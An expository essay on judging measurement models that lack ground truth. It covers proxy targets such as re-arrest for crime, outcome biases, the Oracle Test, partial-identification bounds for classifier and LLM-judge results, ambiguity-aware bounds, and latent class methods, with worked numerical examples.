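# Evaluating measurement models without ground truth: convergent evidence, synthetic experiments and sensitivity analysis

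## What a measurement model is and why no label can check it

A measurement model is a rule, with its assumptions, for estimating an unrecorded quantity from recorded data. Social scientists have long built such models for intelligence and socioeconomic status. Automated decision systems also depend on them, because the quantity a decision should be based on, such as a patient's medical need or an applicant's future job performance, is often missing from every database. Developers usually test a model against ground truth, meaning values of the quantity that they accept as correct, but no such values exist for a measurement model. Researchers instead check whether sources that measure the same thing in different ways agree, run experiments on data whose true values they set themselves, and calculate how far an assumption can fail before a conclusion changes.

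Pretrial detention is a typical case. A judge deciding whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail wants to know whether the person will commit another crime if released. Many judges consult a statistical risk score. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 estimate that over 60 percent of the US population lives in places that use such tools. Courts have records of arrests but not of crimes committed, so the developers of these tools use re-arrest instead.

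In this example, reoffending is the true target, written Y\*. Re-arrest is the proxy, Y, a recorded variable that stands in for the target. The features, X, are what the database holds about the defendant on the day of the decision, such as age and criminal history. The past decision, D, is whether a judge released or detained an earlier defendant. Judges usually also had information that was not in the database, such as how the defendant answered questions at the hearing.

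### Measurement and prediction

Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, divide the building of a decision tool into two steps. In the measurement step, developers construct an estimate of the true target from historical data:

Ŷ\* = Fₘ(X, Zᵣ, D, Y)

Here Fₘ is the measurement model. Zᵣ stands for information that developers have while they build the tool but that the tool will lack in use, such as race or gender where the law bars it from the decision. In the prediction step, developers train a second model to forecast that estimate from what will be available at decision time:

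Ŷ = F̂ₚ(X, D)

Most tools leave D out of this second equation, because the human decides only after seeing the score.

An algorithm learns F̂ₚ from examples that pair features with the value of Ŷ\*. Fₘ cannot be learned this way because the examples would have to pair recorded data with Y\*, which is not recorded. Fₘ therefore depends on assumptions about how the target relates to the data. Without such assumptions, even unlimited data would generally not determine the target.

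Guerdan and colleagues argue that using a proxy as it stands is a measurement model, one that returns Y unchanged and assumes Y\* = Y, though many developers would say that they have only a label. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) separates this into two assumptions. An analyst who uses income to measure socioeconomic status assumes that status equals income, and also that the records capture income without error. Either assumption can fail. The British benefits system Universal Credit measured income over monthly periods that ran from the date of the claim, so a worker paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit. For re-arrest, the first assumption is that every new offence leads to an arrest and every arrest reflects an offence, and the second is that the files list all arrests. COMPAS, a commercial risk tool at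 the centre of much of the fairness debate, defines recidivism as a new arrest for a misdemeanour or felony within two years.

Some other choices of Fₘ replace the assumption that Y\* = Y with a different one. Guerdan and colleagues catalogue a method that takes the experts' own decision as the target where experts decide consistently, and the recorded outcome everywhere else. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) uses national surveys to estimate what share of crimes leads to arrest in each group, then divides arrests by that share to estimate offending.

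### What held-out accuracy tests

The standard check on a prediction model is its accuracy on held-out data, which are cases the developers set aside during training. An example shows what this check covers. Suppose courts release 1,000 people, half from neighbourhood A and half from neighbourhood B, and 40 percent of each group reoffend. Police patrol A heavily and arrest 60 percent of its reoffenders, compared with 30 percent in B. They make no wrongful arrests.

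| | Neighbourhood A | Neighbourhood B |
|---|---|---|
| People released | 500 | 500 |
| Reoffend (Y\*) | 200 | 200 |
| Re-arrested (Y) | 120 | 60 |
| Risk according to re-arrest | 24% | 12% |
| True risk of reoffending | 40% | 40% |

A model trained on re-arrest, with neighbourhood as its only feature, will predict 24 percent for A and 12 percent for B. On held-out data with the same pattern, those predictions match the re-arrest rates exactly. A common summary of accuracy is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Coin tossing gives 0.50. This model's AUC is 0.60 for re-arrest but only 0.50 for reoffending. A court that used its predictions to judge danger would wrongly conclude that people from A are twice as dangerous as people from B, when the two groups are equally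 dangerous.

Removing the neighbourhood would help, but the model would then predict 18 percent for everyone and its held-out AUC for re-arrest would drop to 0.50. A developer who relied on that AUC would put the neighbourhood back. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) makes the same point about real tools, noting that an address in a heavily policed area is correct evidence about future arrests but misleading evidence about future crimes.

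Dividing arrests by arrest rates corrects the comparison, since 120 / 0.6 and 60 / 0.3 both equal 200. But the court's files don't contain the arrest rates. If a survey estimated the rate in B at 40 percent, the estimate for B would be 150 reoffenders, and A would look a third more dangerous. The arrest records are as consistent with 150 reoffenders in B as with 200.

The gap between arrest and offending varies by crime and place. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) warn that the risks of re-arrest and reoffending can differ even for serious violence. When they do, a tool trained on re-arrest will underestimate the risk of reoffending for groups that are more common where arrest rates are low. Developers who try to remove a tool's bias using only re-arrest data may even increase its bias with respect to reoffending.

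PATTERN, a tool used by the US federal prison system, is in this position. It sorts prisoners into risk levels, and those in the lower levels can earn an extra five days of time credits a month. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) tested it on 40,293 people who left federal custody in fiscal year 2019. The review defined general recidivism as any re-arrest or return to custody, reported AUC values between 0.745 and 0.776, and called PATTERN a "strong and valid predictor" of recidivism. The AUC values support that description for re-arrest and return to custody, but they cannot establish how well PATTERN predicts crime. The review also found that the general recidivism tools overpredict risk for Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to white people, but this finding also uses re-arrest as the outcome. The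 prison bureau has begun work on reconviction as an alternative outcome. Reconviction would exclude some unfounded arrests, but it is still a proxy for crime and would also miss crimes that led to no arrest.

High accuracy can also result from how developers chose the proxy. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare about how they choose a target variable. Their five criteria were validity, predictability, simplicity, portability and the resources required, and some data scientists switched targets when the first proved hard to predict. This is sensible engineering under constraints, but it means that a good held-out score may partly reflect the search for something easy to predict. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) adds that nobody knows what level of performance on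 a proxy should count as acceptable.

### Reliability and construct validity

In measurement theory, a measure can go wrong by lacking reliability or construct validity. A reliable measure gives similar results for similar inputs, and the same result later if the thing measured has not changed. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is meant to capture. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) treats random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as a problem of validity.

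Jacobs and Wallach write the nth measurement of a person's height as the true height plus an error, ĥₙ = h + εₙ. If the ruler is unbiased, the errors average out over many readings and the mean approaches h. Both men and women overstate their height on dating sites, men more often and by more, and averaging their reports doesn't remove this bias. If a man of 175 centimetres enters 180 on every profile, his reports are perfectly reliable, but their average is still five centimetres too high.

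Healthcare costs have the same defect, with larger consequences. US health systems have used predicted cost of care to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to those with complex conditions. The measure is reliable in the sense that two analysts who apply the same accounting rules to the same patient will get the same figure. But cost depends on access to care as well as on illness. Jacobs and Wallach discuss the finding by Obermeyer and colleagues that Black and white patients with comparable past needs had very different past costs. A model that predicts cost accurately will reproduce that gap.

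Repeating a measurement tests its reliability without ground truth, which may be why reliability is easier to report than validity. Validity has no single comparable test. Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a matter of degree and distinguish seven aspects, from whether the scores look plausible to how an institution's use of them affects people.

### Five ways a recorded outcome departs from the target

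Missed crimes are only part of the trouble with re-arrest. Guerdan and colleagues list five sources of bias in recorded outcomes:

- Outcome measurement error is a systematic difference between proxy and target, as when one group's crimes lead to arrest more often than another's.
- Intervention effects arise when the decision itself changes the outcome, as when supervision after release prevents an offence.
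- Selective labels are outcomes that exist only for people who received a particular decision, such as re-arrest for released defendants.
- Selection bias occurs when the defendant's characteristics influenced past decisions, so that some groups are over- or under-represented among the recorded outcomes.
- Confounding occurs when something outside the data, perhaps a judge's knowledge that the defendant had a stable home, affected both the decision and the outcome.

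Measurement error can affect any proxy. The other four arise only when a decision influences the outcome, as decisions in courts, hospitals and welfare offices normally do. They also make the target harder to record, even in principle. For a detained defendant, the target is what the person would have done if released, which better policing or record-keeping would not reveal.

The biases can occur together, and correcting one may leave the others. Most of the methods that Guerdan and colleagues catalogued address one or two. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, Chouldechova and G'Sell (2020) consider only measurement error and calculate how much of it would overturn published findings about COMPAS.

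### The Oracle Test

*A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018) presents a thought experiment that helps separate faults of measurement from faults of prediction. The team devised it while working on a tool for the child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls warrant an investigation. The tool shows them a score from 1 to 20 for the likelihood that the child will enter foster care within two years if the county investigates. Foster placement is a proxy for what the staff want to know, which is closer to whether the child faces severe maltreatment or neglect. The team chose placement because it is directly observable and because hotline staff do not decide on it, so they are less likely to bring about the outcome the tool predicted.

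The Oracle Test supposes that an oracle can state with perfect accuracy which children will be placed in foster care, and examines which concerns about the tool would remain. One concern the team found is that reporting and investigation rates differ by race, so placement may track maltreatment more closely for some groups than for others. The team thought this problem was arguably worse in criminal justice, where tools predict re-arrest instead of reoffending. Another concern is that placement risk leaves out considerations that properly enter the decision. The oracle also doesn't give reasons or indicate whether helping the family would prevent the placement.

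In the two-neighbourhood example, a model that predicted re-arrest perfectly would flag 180 people, all of them reoffenders. It would miss the other 220 of the 400 reoffenders, 140 of them in neighbourhood B.

The test is useful because it shows which objections a better algorithm could resolve. When the Allegheny team rebuilt its tool, the AUC rose from 0.74 for a copy of the deployed model to 0.80 for the best new one. Any objection that applies even to an oracle would still apply after that improvement and every later one. However, some of these objections, such as the lack of reasons, have little to do with measurement, and the test doesn't show how large any of the problems is. It also makes missing outcomes easy to overlook. The team trained and tested its models on 46,503 of 76,964 referral records, those that staff had chosen to investigate, although the tool's purpose is to inform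 that choice for every call.

### How experiments have treated the proxy

Researchers who study how people work with algorithms have mostly set this problem aside. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on human decisions with algorithmic help, extending an earlier survey of work from 2018 to 2021. Of these, 66 (about 92 percent) treated the proxy and the target as the same thing. They also assumed that the person and the algorithm saw the same information, and that decisions had no effect on outcomes. Of the other six, one examined measurement error in the detection of toxic comments, two dealt with information the algorithm lacked, one with selection bias, and two with considerations that the prediction target left out. None varied the effect of the decision on the outcome or studied several biases together.

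The figure does not mean that 66 experiments went wrong. In one of them, participants used an algorithm to help estimate the number of jellybeans in a picture. The recorded answer was the true count, which no estimate could change. The difficulty comes when someone applies the result to a courtroom or a clinic. An experiment that scores people against the proxy will record an error when a caseworker overrides a misleading score, and an organisation that relies on such studies may press its staff to follow the tool more closely.

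### Human labels are proxies too

For many targets, having experts read and label the case files produces another proxy rather than ground truth. Guerdan and colleagues treat annotators' ratings of toxic comments, like re-arrest, as a proxy Y for the target Y\*, which here is toxicity. Such ratings depend on the rater, how much context the rater sees and how the instructions define the task.

In *The Measurement Revolution?*, Dell and Rambachan (2026) discuss economists who use AI to code large bodies of text. They distinguish construct validity, which is whether a definition captures the concept the research needs, from what they call observational validity, which is whether a procedure applies that definition faithfully. Suppose a researcher writes detailed rules for when a newspaper article expresses uncertainty about economic policy, and trained readers apply them to a random sample.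 The researcher can use the readers' labels to find a language model's errors in applying the rules and correct for them across the whole collection, but not to check whether the rules describe economic uncertainty well. Dell and Rambachan call such labels "ground truth" because the literature does, but they stress that the term means only the careful application of a well-specified definition.

A check of this kind can find some errors. An independent review of PATTERN's data and code found discrepancies in how the developers had scored and coded the risk items, and the Department of Justice rebuilt the tool. A reviewer who went back to the arrest files could also find a re-arrest that a clerk had recorded against the wrong person, but not an offence that the police never learned about.

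## What data without labels can and cannot determine

In the two-neighbourhood example, ten more years of arrest records would not settle whether neighbourhood B has 150 reoffenders or 200. Economists call this an identification problem. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of a given kind and stated assumptions would together determine its value.

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, separates identification from statistical imprecision, a distinction that the economist Tjalling Koopmans formalised in 1949. Imprecision arises because researchers see only a sample, and it shrinks as the sample grows. To isolate identification, Koopmans supposed that the researcher already knows the full distribution of the observations and asked what would remain unknown.

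Data can also narrow down a quantity without determining its exact value. The identified set contains all values that fit both the data and the stated assumptions. It may be a single value, a range, or every logically possible value. Molinari's *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes a procedure that starts with the set the data alone allow, then adds assumptions in steps and reports how each step changes the set.

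### Why reports alone leave every answer open

Suppose a benefits agency wants to know what share of 1,000 claims are fraudulent. A classifier marks 300 as fraudulent, but nobody knows which claims it classified correctly. In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove that, without further assumptions, such a result is consistent with any prevalence from 0 to 1. They wrote about large language models that label text, but the argument applies to any measure of a yes-or-no target.

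Let θ be the prevalence and p(u) the share of all cases that receive report u. Let q₁(u) be that share among real positives and q₀(u) the share among real negatives. Then:

p(u) = (1 − θ) q₀(u) + θ q₁(u)

The data determine only p(u). Suppose reports have the same distribution among real positives and real negatives, so that q₀ and q₁ both equal p. The right-hand side becomes (1 − θ) p(u) + θ p(u), which equals p(u) for every value of θ. The data therefore cannot rule out any prevalence.

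Two possible states of the world show the problem in numbers:

| | If 100 claims are fraudulent | If 900 claims are fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims marked positive | 30 | 270 |
| Honest claims marked positive | 270 | 30 |
| Total marked positive | 300 | 300 |

The classifier is useless in both columns, since it marks 30 percent of fraudulent claims and 30 percent of honest ones. An agency may be right that it would never have bought a useless classifier, but it needs evidence other than the 300 marks to support that belief.

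Running the classifier on a million claims would measure the 30 percent more precisely but would not change the argument. Chen and colleagues also prove a version for finite samples. If a procedure always returns an interval, and that interval contains the true prevalence at least 95 percent of the time even when the reports might be uninformative, then the procedure must return the entire range from 0 to 1 at least 90 percent of the time, however large the sample.

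Adding more classifiers doesn't help either. The proof still holds if u stands for a pattern of reports, such as a yes from the first two classifiers and a no from the third. Ten classifiers could agree on every claim because they all react to the same irrelevant feature, such as a misspelt address. Language models are prone to shared errors because developers train them on overlapping text with similar methods. Many older techniques avoid the problem by assuming conditional independence, meaning that measures make unrelated errors once the target's value is given. Chen and colleagues decline to make that assumption for language models.

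A milder assumption is that fraudulent claims receive at least as many positive marks as honest ones. This is plausible, but it still allows both to receive equally many, which is the case the proof uses, so the identified set still runs from 0 to 1. Requiring strictly more marks would exclude only the two endpoints, because the difference could be arbitrarily small.

Assuming a minimum difference narrows the set. Suppose the classifier marks at least 40 percent of fraudulent claims and at most 20 percent of honest ones, so that each rate is at least ten points from the 30 percent it marks overall. The prevalence of fraud must then lie between 12.5 and 75 percent. Chen and colleagues recommend treating such an assumption as a sensitivity analysis unless independent evidence supports it.

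### What minimum accuracy rates add

Outside knowledge about the classifier's accuracy narrows the set further. Suppose the agency has good reason to believe that the true positive rate is at least a = 0.8 and the true negative rate is at least b = 0.9. The share of positive reports is w = 0.3.

The upper bound follows from the true positive rate. The classifier marks at least 80 percent of fraudulent claims, so w must be at least aθ. Rearranging gives:

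θ ≤ w / a = 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375

The lower bound follows from the true negative rate. The classifier marks at most 10 percent of honest claims, and it cannot mark more than all of the fraudulent ones. So w is at most θ + (1 − b)(1 − θ), which gives:

θ ≥ (w + b − 1) / b = 0.2 / 0.9 ≈ 0.22

Between 222 and 375 of the 1,000 claims are therefore fraudulent. If 375 are fraudulent, the classifier misses 75 of them and marks no honest claims. If 222 are fraudulent, it catches all of them and also marks 78 honest claims. Chen and colleagues show that these bounds are sharp, meaning that every value between them fits the data and both minimum rates. Further analysis of the same marks cannot narrow the range without another assumption.

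The range matters to claimants as well as to the agency's statisticians, because at the upper end everyone with a marked claim has committed fraud, while at the lower end about a quarter are honest.

If the agency knew both rates exactly, the equation would have only one unknown and the prevalence would be a single value:

θ = (w + b − 1) / (a + b − 1) = 0.2 / 0.7 ≈ 0.29

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this formula from the same equation and credits it to Rogan and Gladen (1978). The denominator is the Youden index, J, which is 0 for a useless measure and 1 for a perfect one.

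| Assumption about the classifier | Prevalence that fits 300 marks in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 to 100% |
| Marks fraudulent claims at least as often as honest ones | 0 to 100% |
| Marks at least 40% of fraudulent claims and at most 20% of honest ones | 12.5% to 75% |
| True positive rate at least 0.8, true negative rate at least 0.9 | 22.2% to 37.5% |
| True positive rate exactly 0.8, true negative rate exactly 0.9 | 28.6% |
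| Makes no errors | 30% |

The figure of 28.6 percent is more precise than the range above it only because the agency replaced "at least" with "exactly". If the true positive rate were 0.95, the prevalence would be 23.5 percent, a value that only the range allows for. An agency that reported all 300 marks as frauds would be making the strongest assumption in the table.

### Where the rates come from

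Analysts normally estimate the two rates from a calibration dataset, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. Each case in such a dataset has both the classifier's report and a label accepted as correct. No such cases exist for the target of a measurement model, so the analyst has to take the rates from another place, period or population and assume that they apply to the target.

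Correcting results with error rates from a separate calibration dataset assumes that the rates are the same in both sets. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) considers such a correction for 300 target cases, using error rates from a separate audit of 288 rows. Auditing more rows would narrow the resulting interval but wouldn't remove the assumption.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a severe example of this problem, using biology questions with a known answer key. A language model, Mistral Large, judged the answers that Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 gave to the same questions. Its Youden index was 0.382 on Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.094 on Gemma 3's. According to the answer key, Gemma 3 was the more accurate of the two by 4.8 percentage points.

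The judge's raw marks put Gemma 3 behind by 12.7 points. Correcting them with a single set of error rates for both models made the result worse, and Gemma 3 appeared to be behind by 33 points, with a 95 percent interval from 49 to 19 points behind. Estimating the rates separately for each model gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, which contains the truth but is too wide to be useful.

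Part of the problem is that the formula divides by J. An error of one percentage point in the share of positive reports changes the estimate by 1.4 points when J is 0.7, and by more than 10 points when J is 0.094. Users of a weak measure therefore need to know its error rates far more precisely than users of a strong one, but they are unlikely to know them that well. In Fiedler's experiment, the rates did not carry over between two sets of answers to the same questions. An analyst who applies one city's arrest rates to another assumes that they hold across a much larger difference.

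### A test on toxic text

Chen and colleagues tried their bounds on a task where experts had already settled the labels. Three language models had classified 1,000 responses as toxic or not, and the experts judged 65.0 percent of them toxic. The bounds use each model's measured error rates as the minimum rates a and b:

| | True positive rate | True negative rate | Positive reports | Bounds on prevalence |
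|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.795 | 0.871 | 56.2% | 49.7% to 70.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.662 | 0.849 | 48.3% | 39.1% to 73.0% |
| Claude-2 | 0.345 | 0.863 | 27.2% | 15.6% to 78.9% |
| Average, if only the number of votes is kept | 0.601 | 0.861 | 43.9% | 34.8% to 73.1% |

All three models' intervals contain the experts' figure. The true prevalence must lie within all three intervals, which overlap from 49.7 to 70.7 percent. That range is GPT-4's interval, so the other two models do not narrow it.

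Knowing which reports came from GPT-4 narrows the interval. Many datasets record only how many models voted "toxic", so analysts using them have to work with average error rates, which widens the interval from 20.9 points to 38.3. For a further 28,194 items, the dataset held only vote counts, and the bounds ran from 55.4 to 100 percent.

These figures make the method look slightly better than it is, because the error rates came from the same 1,000 responses as the reports. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with a cautious lower limit for each rate. The interval widened to 27.7 points with the models' identities and to 48.0 points without them. This calculation still needed expert labels, so it demonstrates the bounds but does not remove the need for ground truth.

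The same data show that unanimous votes are not a safe substitute for labels. The three models were all wrong on 14.2 percent of the toxic responses, which none of them flagged, and on 4.3 percent of the harmless ones, which all of them flagged.

Using several measures can also reveal a problem if their bounds do not overlap. Suppose a second fraud classifier, with the same assumed minimum rates, marks 600 of the 1,000 claims. Its bounds are 55.6 to 75 percent, while those of the first classifier end at 37.5 percent. Either at least one of the assumed rates is wrong or the two classifiers are measuring different things, and the data cannot show which. An overlap would not confirm the assumptions either, since wrong rates can also produce overlapping bounds.

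### What a wide range can settle

By 6 April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, health authorities had tested only about 0.5 percent of the population in Illinois, 1.7 percent in New York and 1.2 percent in Italy. The outcome was missing for everyone else, as with selective labels in the courts.

*Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) uses test data to bound the share of people infected in Illinois, New York and Italy. With no assumption about untested people, each range was more than 98 percentage points wide. Manski and Molinari then assumed that positive results were correct, that between 10 and 40 percent of people who tested negative were infected, and that infection was no more common among untested people than among tested ones. The third assumption was credible because doctors mostly tested people with symptoms or known contacts. Together, the assumptions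 narrowed the ranges to 0.1 to 51.7 percent for Illinois, 0.8 to 64.5 percent for New York and 0.3 to 51.0 percent for Italy.

Assuming that infection was no more common among untested people than among tested people roughly halved these ranges. The test results and the accuracy assumptions already limited the infection rate among tested people, so this assumption also limited the rate among everyone else. A similar assumption did not help in the fraud example because it compared two rates that were both unknown.

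Even ranges this wide can answer some questions. In Italy, 12.5 percent of people with confirmed infections had died. Manski and Molinari's upper bound on the death rate among all infected people was 8.6 percent, so under their assumptions the rate among confirmed cases overstated the risk of dying from an infection.

A court could reason similarly by assuming that detained defendants are at least as likely to reoffend as released ones. This assumption would give a minimum risk for the detained group but no maximum. The court would also be taking for granted that judges have been detaining the right people, which is often the point in dispute.

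### When no correct label exists

Every calculation so far assumes that each case has an unrecorded true value, such as whether a claim is fraudulent. For some targets this assumption fails because the definition doesn't settle every case. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, point out that a correct rating may not exist where the items or the rating criteria are ambiguous, or where raters disagree on principle.

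Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, give three possible reasons why a language model and a human reader label a text differently: the model is wrong, the human is wrong, or the text and the coding rules permit both labels. To find out how common the third is, they took one classification task from each of 14 published political science studies. The three of them and 13 language models labelled 100 texts per task using identical instructions.

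Models tended to disagree with human readers on the same texts that the readers disagreed about among themselves. In the tasks where human readers were more consistent, models matched a given reader about 89 percent of the time when the other two readers agreed, and 66 percent of the time when they did not. Ambiguous texts would produce this pattern, but so would difficult texts with one right answer that people and models often miss.

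Changing the instructions provides better evidence. For one task, Nakamura and colleagues wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the three readers rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The readers had seen the texts before, which may account for some of the gain. However, the researchers also randomly assigned paid online workers to the old or new instructions, and those with the new ones disagreed less with each other. So at least part of the original disagreement came from the rules. Clearer rules also have a drawback, because a rule as simple as counting a keyword would produce near-perfect agreement but could miss the concept altogether.

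Some texts will remain ambiguous under any usable rules. For these, Nakamura and colleagues propose ambiguity-aware bounds. Let Lᵢ be the label of text i, 1 for positive and 0 for negative, and let Aᵢ be 1 if the text is ambiguous and 0 if it is clear. With N texts, the bounds on the share of positives are:

lower bound = (1/N) Σ (1 − Aᵢ) Lᵢ

upper bound = (1/N) Σ [(1 − Aᵢ) Lᵢ + Aᵢ]

The lower bound counts every ambiguous text as negative, and the upper bound counts every one as positive. If 120 of 1,000 texts are ambiguous and 250 of the other 880 are labeled positive, the share of positives lies between 25 and 37 percent.

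The basic version of these bounds assumes that the clear texts are labelled correctly, though an extension uses reviewers' corrections to relax this assumption. Reviewers must also recognise ambiguous texts. Calling a clear text ambiguous only widens the bounds, but missing an ambiguous one can make them too narrow, so Nakamura and colleagues advise reviewers to mark a text as ambiguous whenever they cannot rule out another defensible label.

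Because reviewing every text would be expensive, reviewers judge only a random sample, while several language models label the whole collection. The analyst uses disagreement between the models to predict which texts are ambiguous, then uses the sample to estimate the error in that prediction and correct the bounds. The random sample is essential because the models may all give a text the same label even when another label is equally defensible.

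Nakamura and colleagues used the method to reanalyse a study of which countries present climate change as a security issue at the United Nations. They reviewed 200 randomly chosen passages from speeches and judged 24 of them ambiguous. One called climate change a grave threat to human survival but did not suggest that the Security Council should deal with it. Two standard analyses, which assign one label to every passage, gave fairly precise estimates, but the bounds showed that other defensible labels for the ambiguous passages could reverse the sign of an estimated coefficient.

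A common alternative is to average the labels that different readers choose. Averaging suits cases where one label is right and the readers are unsure which. Nakamura and colleagues argue that when several labels are defensible, the average defines a new quantity that depends on how much weight each interpretation gets. If two of three readers call a passage a security claim, a score of two-thirds shows how the readers split but doesn't settle what "security claim" means.

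The remedy therefore depends on whether the truth is unknown or undefined. Better evidence about error rates would narrow the bounds on fraud. But if a child protection agency's definition of neglect allows one caseworker to call a case neglect and another to call it poverty, such evidence would not settle the case. The agency would first have to decide what it means by neglect.

### Naming the assumption

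Manski sums up empirical research as "assumptions + data → conclusions". His "law of decreasing credibility" holds that stronger assumptions make an inference less credible. In the fraud example, every row of the table uses the same 300 marks, and each narrower answer requires the agency to assume more about its classifier.

The methods researchers use in place of ground truth also depend on assumptions. Agreement between two sources supports a measure only to the extent that they don't share errors. A synthetic experiment is informative about real cases if the errors the experimenter builds in resemble the real ones, and a sensitivity analysis needs someone to judge how large a failure is plausible. Since the data cannot supply these assumptions, whoever uses a method has to state them. An agency that publishes a fraud rate of 29 percent should also publish the rates of 0.8 and 0.9 used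 to calculate it and explain where they came from, so that a claimant or a court can challenge them.

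## Estimating error rates from several imperfect measures

The benefits agency could narrow its estimate of fraud only by using error rates from an outside source. An agency with several measures of the same claims may be able to calculate those rates from how often the measures agree. This calculation doesn't require labels, but it assumes conditional independence, meaning that the measures' errors are unrelated among fraudulent claims and, separately, among honest ones.

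Much of this work comes from medicine, where many diseases have no test that doctors can treat as perfect. In a 1988 review, Walter and Irwig noted that about a third of medical articles evaluating a diagnostic test used no well-defined gold standard. Without one, researchers usually use a latent class model. It divides cases into unobserved classes, such as fraudulent and honest claims, and estimates each class's size and each measure's error rates.

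### Three measures in one population

Two yes-or-no measures produce four patterns of reports. The shares of these patterns must add up to one, so only three are free to vary. There are five unknowns: the prevalence and each measure's true positive and true negative rates. A third measure raises the number of patterns to eight, which gives seven free shares for seven unknowns.

Equal numbers don't guarantee a solution, but here one exists. Let Tᵢ be 1 when measure i reports a positive and 0 otherwise, and let wᵢ be its overall share of positive reports. As before, θ is the prevalence and Jᵢ the Youden index. Among real positives, the average of Tᵢ is above wᵢ by (1 − θ)Jᵢ. Among real negatives it is below wᵢ by θJᵢ. If errors are conditionally independent, the covariance of two measures is therefore:

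cᵢⱼ = θ(1 − θ)²JᵢJⱼ + (1 − θ)θ²JᵢJⱼ = θ(1 − θ)JᵢJⱼ

The same reasoning gives the third central moment, which is the average of (T₁ − w₁)(T₂ − w₂)(T₃ − w₃) over all cases:

m = θ(1 − θ)(1 − 2θ)J₁J₂J₃

Squaring m and dividing by the product of the three covariances removes the Youden indices:

k = m² / (c₁₂c₁₃c₂₃) = (1 − 2θ)² / (θ(1 − θ))

Since (1 − 2θ)² equals 1 − 4θ(1 − θ), it follows that θ(1 − θ) = 1 / (k + 4). The covariances then give each Youden index, for example J₁² = c₁₂c₁₃ / (c₂₃θ(1 − θ)). The true positive rate of measure 1 is w₁ + (1 − θ)J₁, and its false positive rate is w₁ − θJ₁.

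Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent. Two software classifiers and a caseworker each judge every claim, and each has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a true negative rate of 0.9. The agency doesn't know the prevalence or the error rates. It sees that each measure marks 24 percent of claims as fraudulent and that any two measures have 1,360 marked claims in common. Independent measures would have only 576 in common, so each covariance is 0.136 − 0.0576 = 0.0784. The third moment is 0.0329, so k is 2.25 and θ(1 − θ) is 0.16. The prevalence is then 0.20, and the formulas return a Youden index of 0.7 and the correct error rates for all three measures.

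A prevalence of 0.80 also satisfies θ(1 − θ) = 0.16. In that solution, most claims are fraudulent, and each measure marks 10 percent of the fraudulent claims and 80 percent of the honest ones. This solution fits the data equally well because it only swaps the names of the two classes. The agency can rule out this solution by assuming that at least one measure marks fraudulent claims more often than honest ones.

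### Two measures in two populations

An analyst with only two measures can sometimes use a second population instead of a third measure. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests*, considered a new test and a standard test with unknown error rates, both given to each person sampled from two populations. Each population provides three free frequencies, and the total of six equals the number of unknowns (four error rates and two prevalences).

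The method works because the difference between the populations in a test's share of positive results equals the difference in prevalence times the test's Youden index. These differences, together with the covariance in each population, determine the six unknowns, again up to swapping the labels. If the prevalences are equal, the differences are zero and the second population adds no information.

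*An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, by Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), lists the three assumptions of this design: the populations differ in prevalence, each test has the same accuracy in both, and the tests' errors are conditionally independent. The two neighbourhoods in the policing example would violate the first assumption because their reoffending rates are the same, and the second because their arrest rates differ even so.

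### Continuous measures

A similar calculation works for quantities such as temperature or soil moisture. Earth scientists call it triple collocation and use it to compare satellite readings, ground sensors and weather models. Each source is assumed to follow a straight line plus an error:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + βᵢY\* + εᵢ

If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the target, the covariance of sources 1 and 2, c₁₂, is β₁β₂ times the variance of Y\*. So c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃ is the part of source 1's variance that comes from the target, and the remainder is the variance of its error. For example, if three sources have variances of 5, 6 and 8, and every covariance is 4, their error variances are 1, 2 and 4.

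Triple collocation estimates only random error. The analyst has to choose one source as the reference for scale and zero point, and any constant bias in that source passes into the results. If the reference thermometer reads two degrees too high, the method will adjust the other two thermometers to match it.

### Raters with many categories

A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene's 1979 model extends the approach to any number of raters and categories. It gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table of how often that rater assigns each label to items of each true class. The model assumes that raters' labels are independent given the true class.

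The estimation alternates between two steps. It starts with guesses for the prevalence and the confusion matrices and uses them to calculate the probability that each item belongs to each class. It then recalculates the prevalence and the matrices, weighting each item by those probabilities. With the correct rates in the fraud example, a claim with two positive reports and one negative has a 78 percent chance of being fraudulent, so it counts as 0.78 of a fraudulent claim and 0.22 of an honest one. The steps repeat until the fit stops improving.

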